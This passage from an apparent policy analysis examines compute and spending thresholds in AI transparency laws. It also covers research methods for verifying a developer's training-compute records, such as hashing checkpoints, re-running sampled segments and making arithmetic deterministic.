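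If a legislature dropped the compute threshold and kept only the spending test, there would still be disputes over coverage, though of a kind auditors are used to. The hypothetical developer spends $438 million a year on computing, or about $1.3 billion over 36 months, but the bill's definition covers spending on developing, training and evaluating AI and doesn't mention serving customers. If research took 60 percent of the computing, the total would be about $790 million, and coverage would depend on how much the company paid its researchers.

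Bommasani and colleagues oppose general company-level thresholds. They point to DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer that built an influential model, and warn that such thresholds could cover big companies in other industries that are only exploring AI. Their warning is mainly about generic measures such as headcount, so testing AI spending instead would partly address it. A spending test could still cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving software without training a general-purpose model, but keeping the foundation-model requirement would exclude it. Curl's suggestion in Lawfare to limit coverage to companies with a substantial AI development business would help exclude application companies like Airbnb.

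A company test also does not determine which models need a transparency report. A legislature could require one for every foundation model that a covered company releases, but that would produce many reports on small and harmless models.

Bommasani and colleagues would have lawmakers use compute, if at all, only as a simple first filter to identify companies for closer scrutiny. This suits the available evidence better than the current laws do, because an estimate that is off by 30 percent is good enough to decide which companies to question. A second test could then be used to determine which of them owe the safety documents.

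### Checking a training record by re-running parts of it

All of these changes except the spending test still rely to some extent on records that the developer or its suppliers create. Computer scientists have been working on ways to check a training record without simply trusting the company. The starting point is Shavit (2023), *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposed a system for enforcing rules on large training runs. Applied to a compute threshold, the central procedure would work like this:

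1. Before training, the developer fixes its code and settings and generates the model's starting weights from a random number that it can't choose. This stops it from passing off a partly trained model as a new one.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints and computes a hash of each one and of the data used since the last. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, but doesn't reveal what the file contains. The developer lodges the hashes with an outsider as it goes.
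3. After training, a checker chooses some of the segments between checkpoints. The developer supplies the files, and the checker confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The checker re-runs each chosen segment from its first checkpoint and compares the result with the next one. If the record is honest, the two should be nearly identical.
5. The checker adds up the operations in all the segments.

A developer could still train a second model in secret and submit no record of it. Shavit proposed having the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and tracking who owns the chips. An inspector could then ask for a training record that explained each snapshot.

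Re-running a sample is affordable. If the hypothetical developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, its 2.5 million steps would make 2,500 segments. Re-running 25 of them would take 1 percent of the original computing, about 720,000 GPU-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the checker picks *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

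**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

If a tenth of the segments were false, 25 random checks would catch the developer about 93 percent of the time. But a developer could hide 600,000 extra steps in a single segment, which 25 random checks would have only a 1 percent chance of finding. The checker therefore also has to look for suspicious segments, such as one in which the weights changed or the model improved far more than 1,000 steps could explain.

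Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed this kind of check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their method relies on the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for data that the developer says it used, the record is probably false. In experiments with language models including GPT-2, the method caught a wide range of attempts to cheat. It was less able to detect small amounts of secretly added data, but this weakness would matter only for a developer very close to the threshold.

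Exact comparison is difficult because computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. These differences grow over thousands of training steps. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer records certain rounding decisions for the checker to copy. The method reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters. The hypothetical model has about 3,000 times as many active parameters as the largest of these.

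*Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) instead makes chips do their arithmetic in a fixed order, so that different machines produce identical results. If two parties run the same job and get different results, a referee finds the first step where they differ, then the first calculation that differs within that step, and redoes only that calculation. A court-appointed expert with little computing power could act as the referee, though someone else would first have to repeat the disputed segment.

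Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because the model generates much of its own training data and the checker has to reproduce that too. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that should have produced one answer, and got 80 different answers. After the company rewrote some of the underlying software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

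If power measurements like Gargiulo's worked on more than one chip, they could complement these methods by revealing a training run that a developer had left out of its records.

No public test appears to have checked a whole run close to 10^26 operations. Large runs crash, restart and change their number of chips partway through, and each of these events can alter the order of the arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network. Reinforcement learning may also involve websites or other outside software that responds differently each time.

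Storage is a further cost. If the hypothetical model had 2 trillion parameters, a checkpoint complete enough to resume training might take up 24 terabytes, and storing 2,500 checkpoints would cost around $1.2 million a month at typical cloud prices. Keeping one in ten would cut that to $120,000, but each segment would then take ten times as much computing to re-run. The checker would also need the weights and data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets, so the work would have to be done on secure machines.

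Even a perfect re-run wouldn't settle every dispute about the count, because it would confirm only the operations that turned the starting weights into the final ones. The developer would have to keep a separate record of the operations another model used to write the training data.

States could use part of the method before full re-running works. A law could require developers near the threshold to file hashes of their ordinary training logs every day, which would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets. A court could then use the hashes to confirm that nobody had rewritten the logs after the subpoena arrived, though they wouldn't prove that the logs were accurate when the developer made them.
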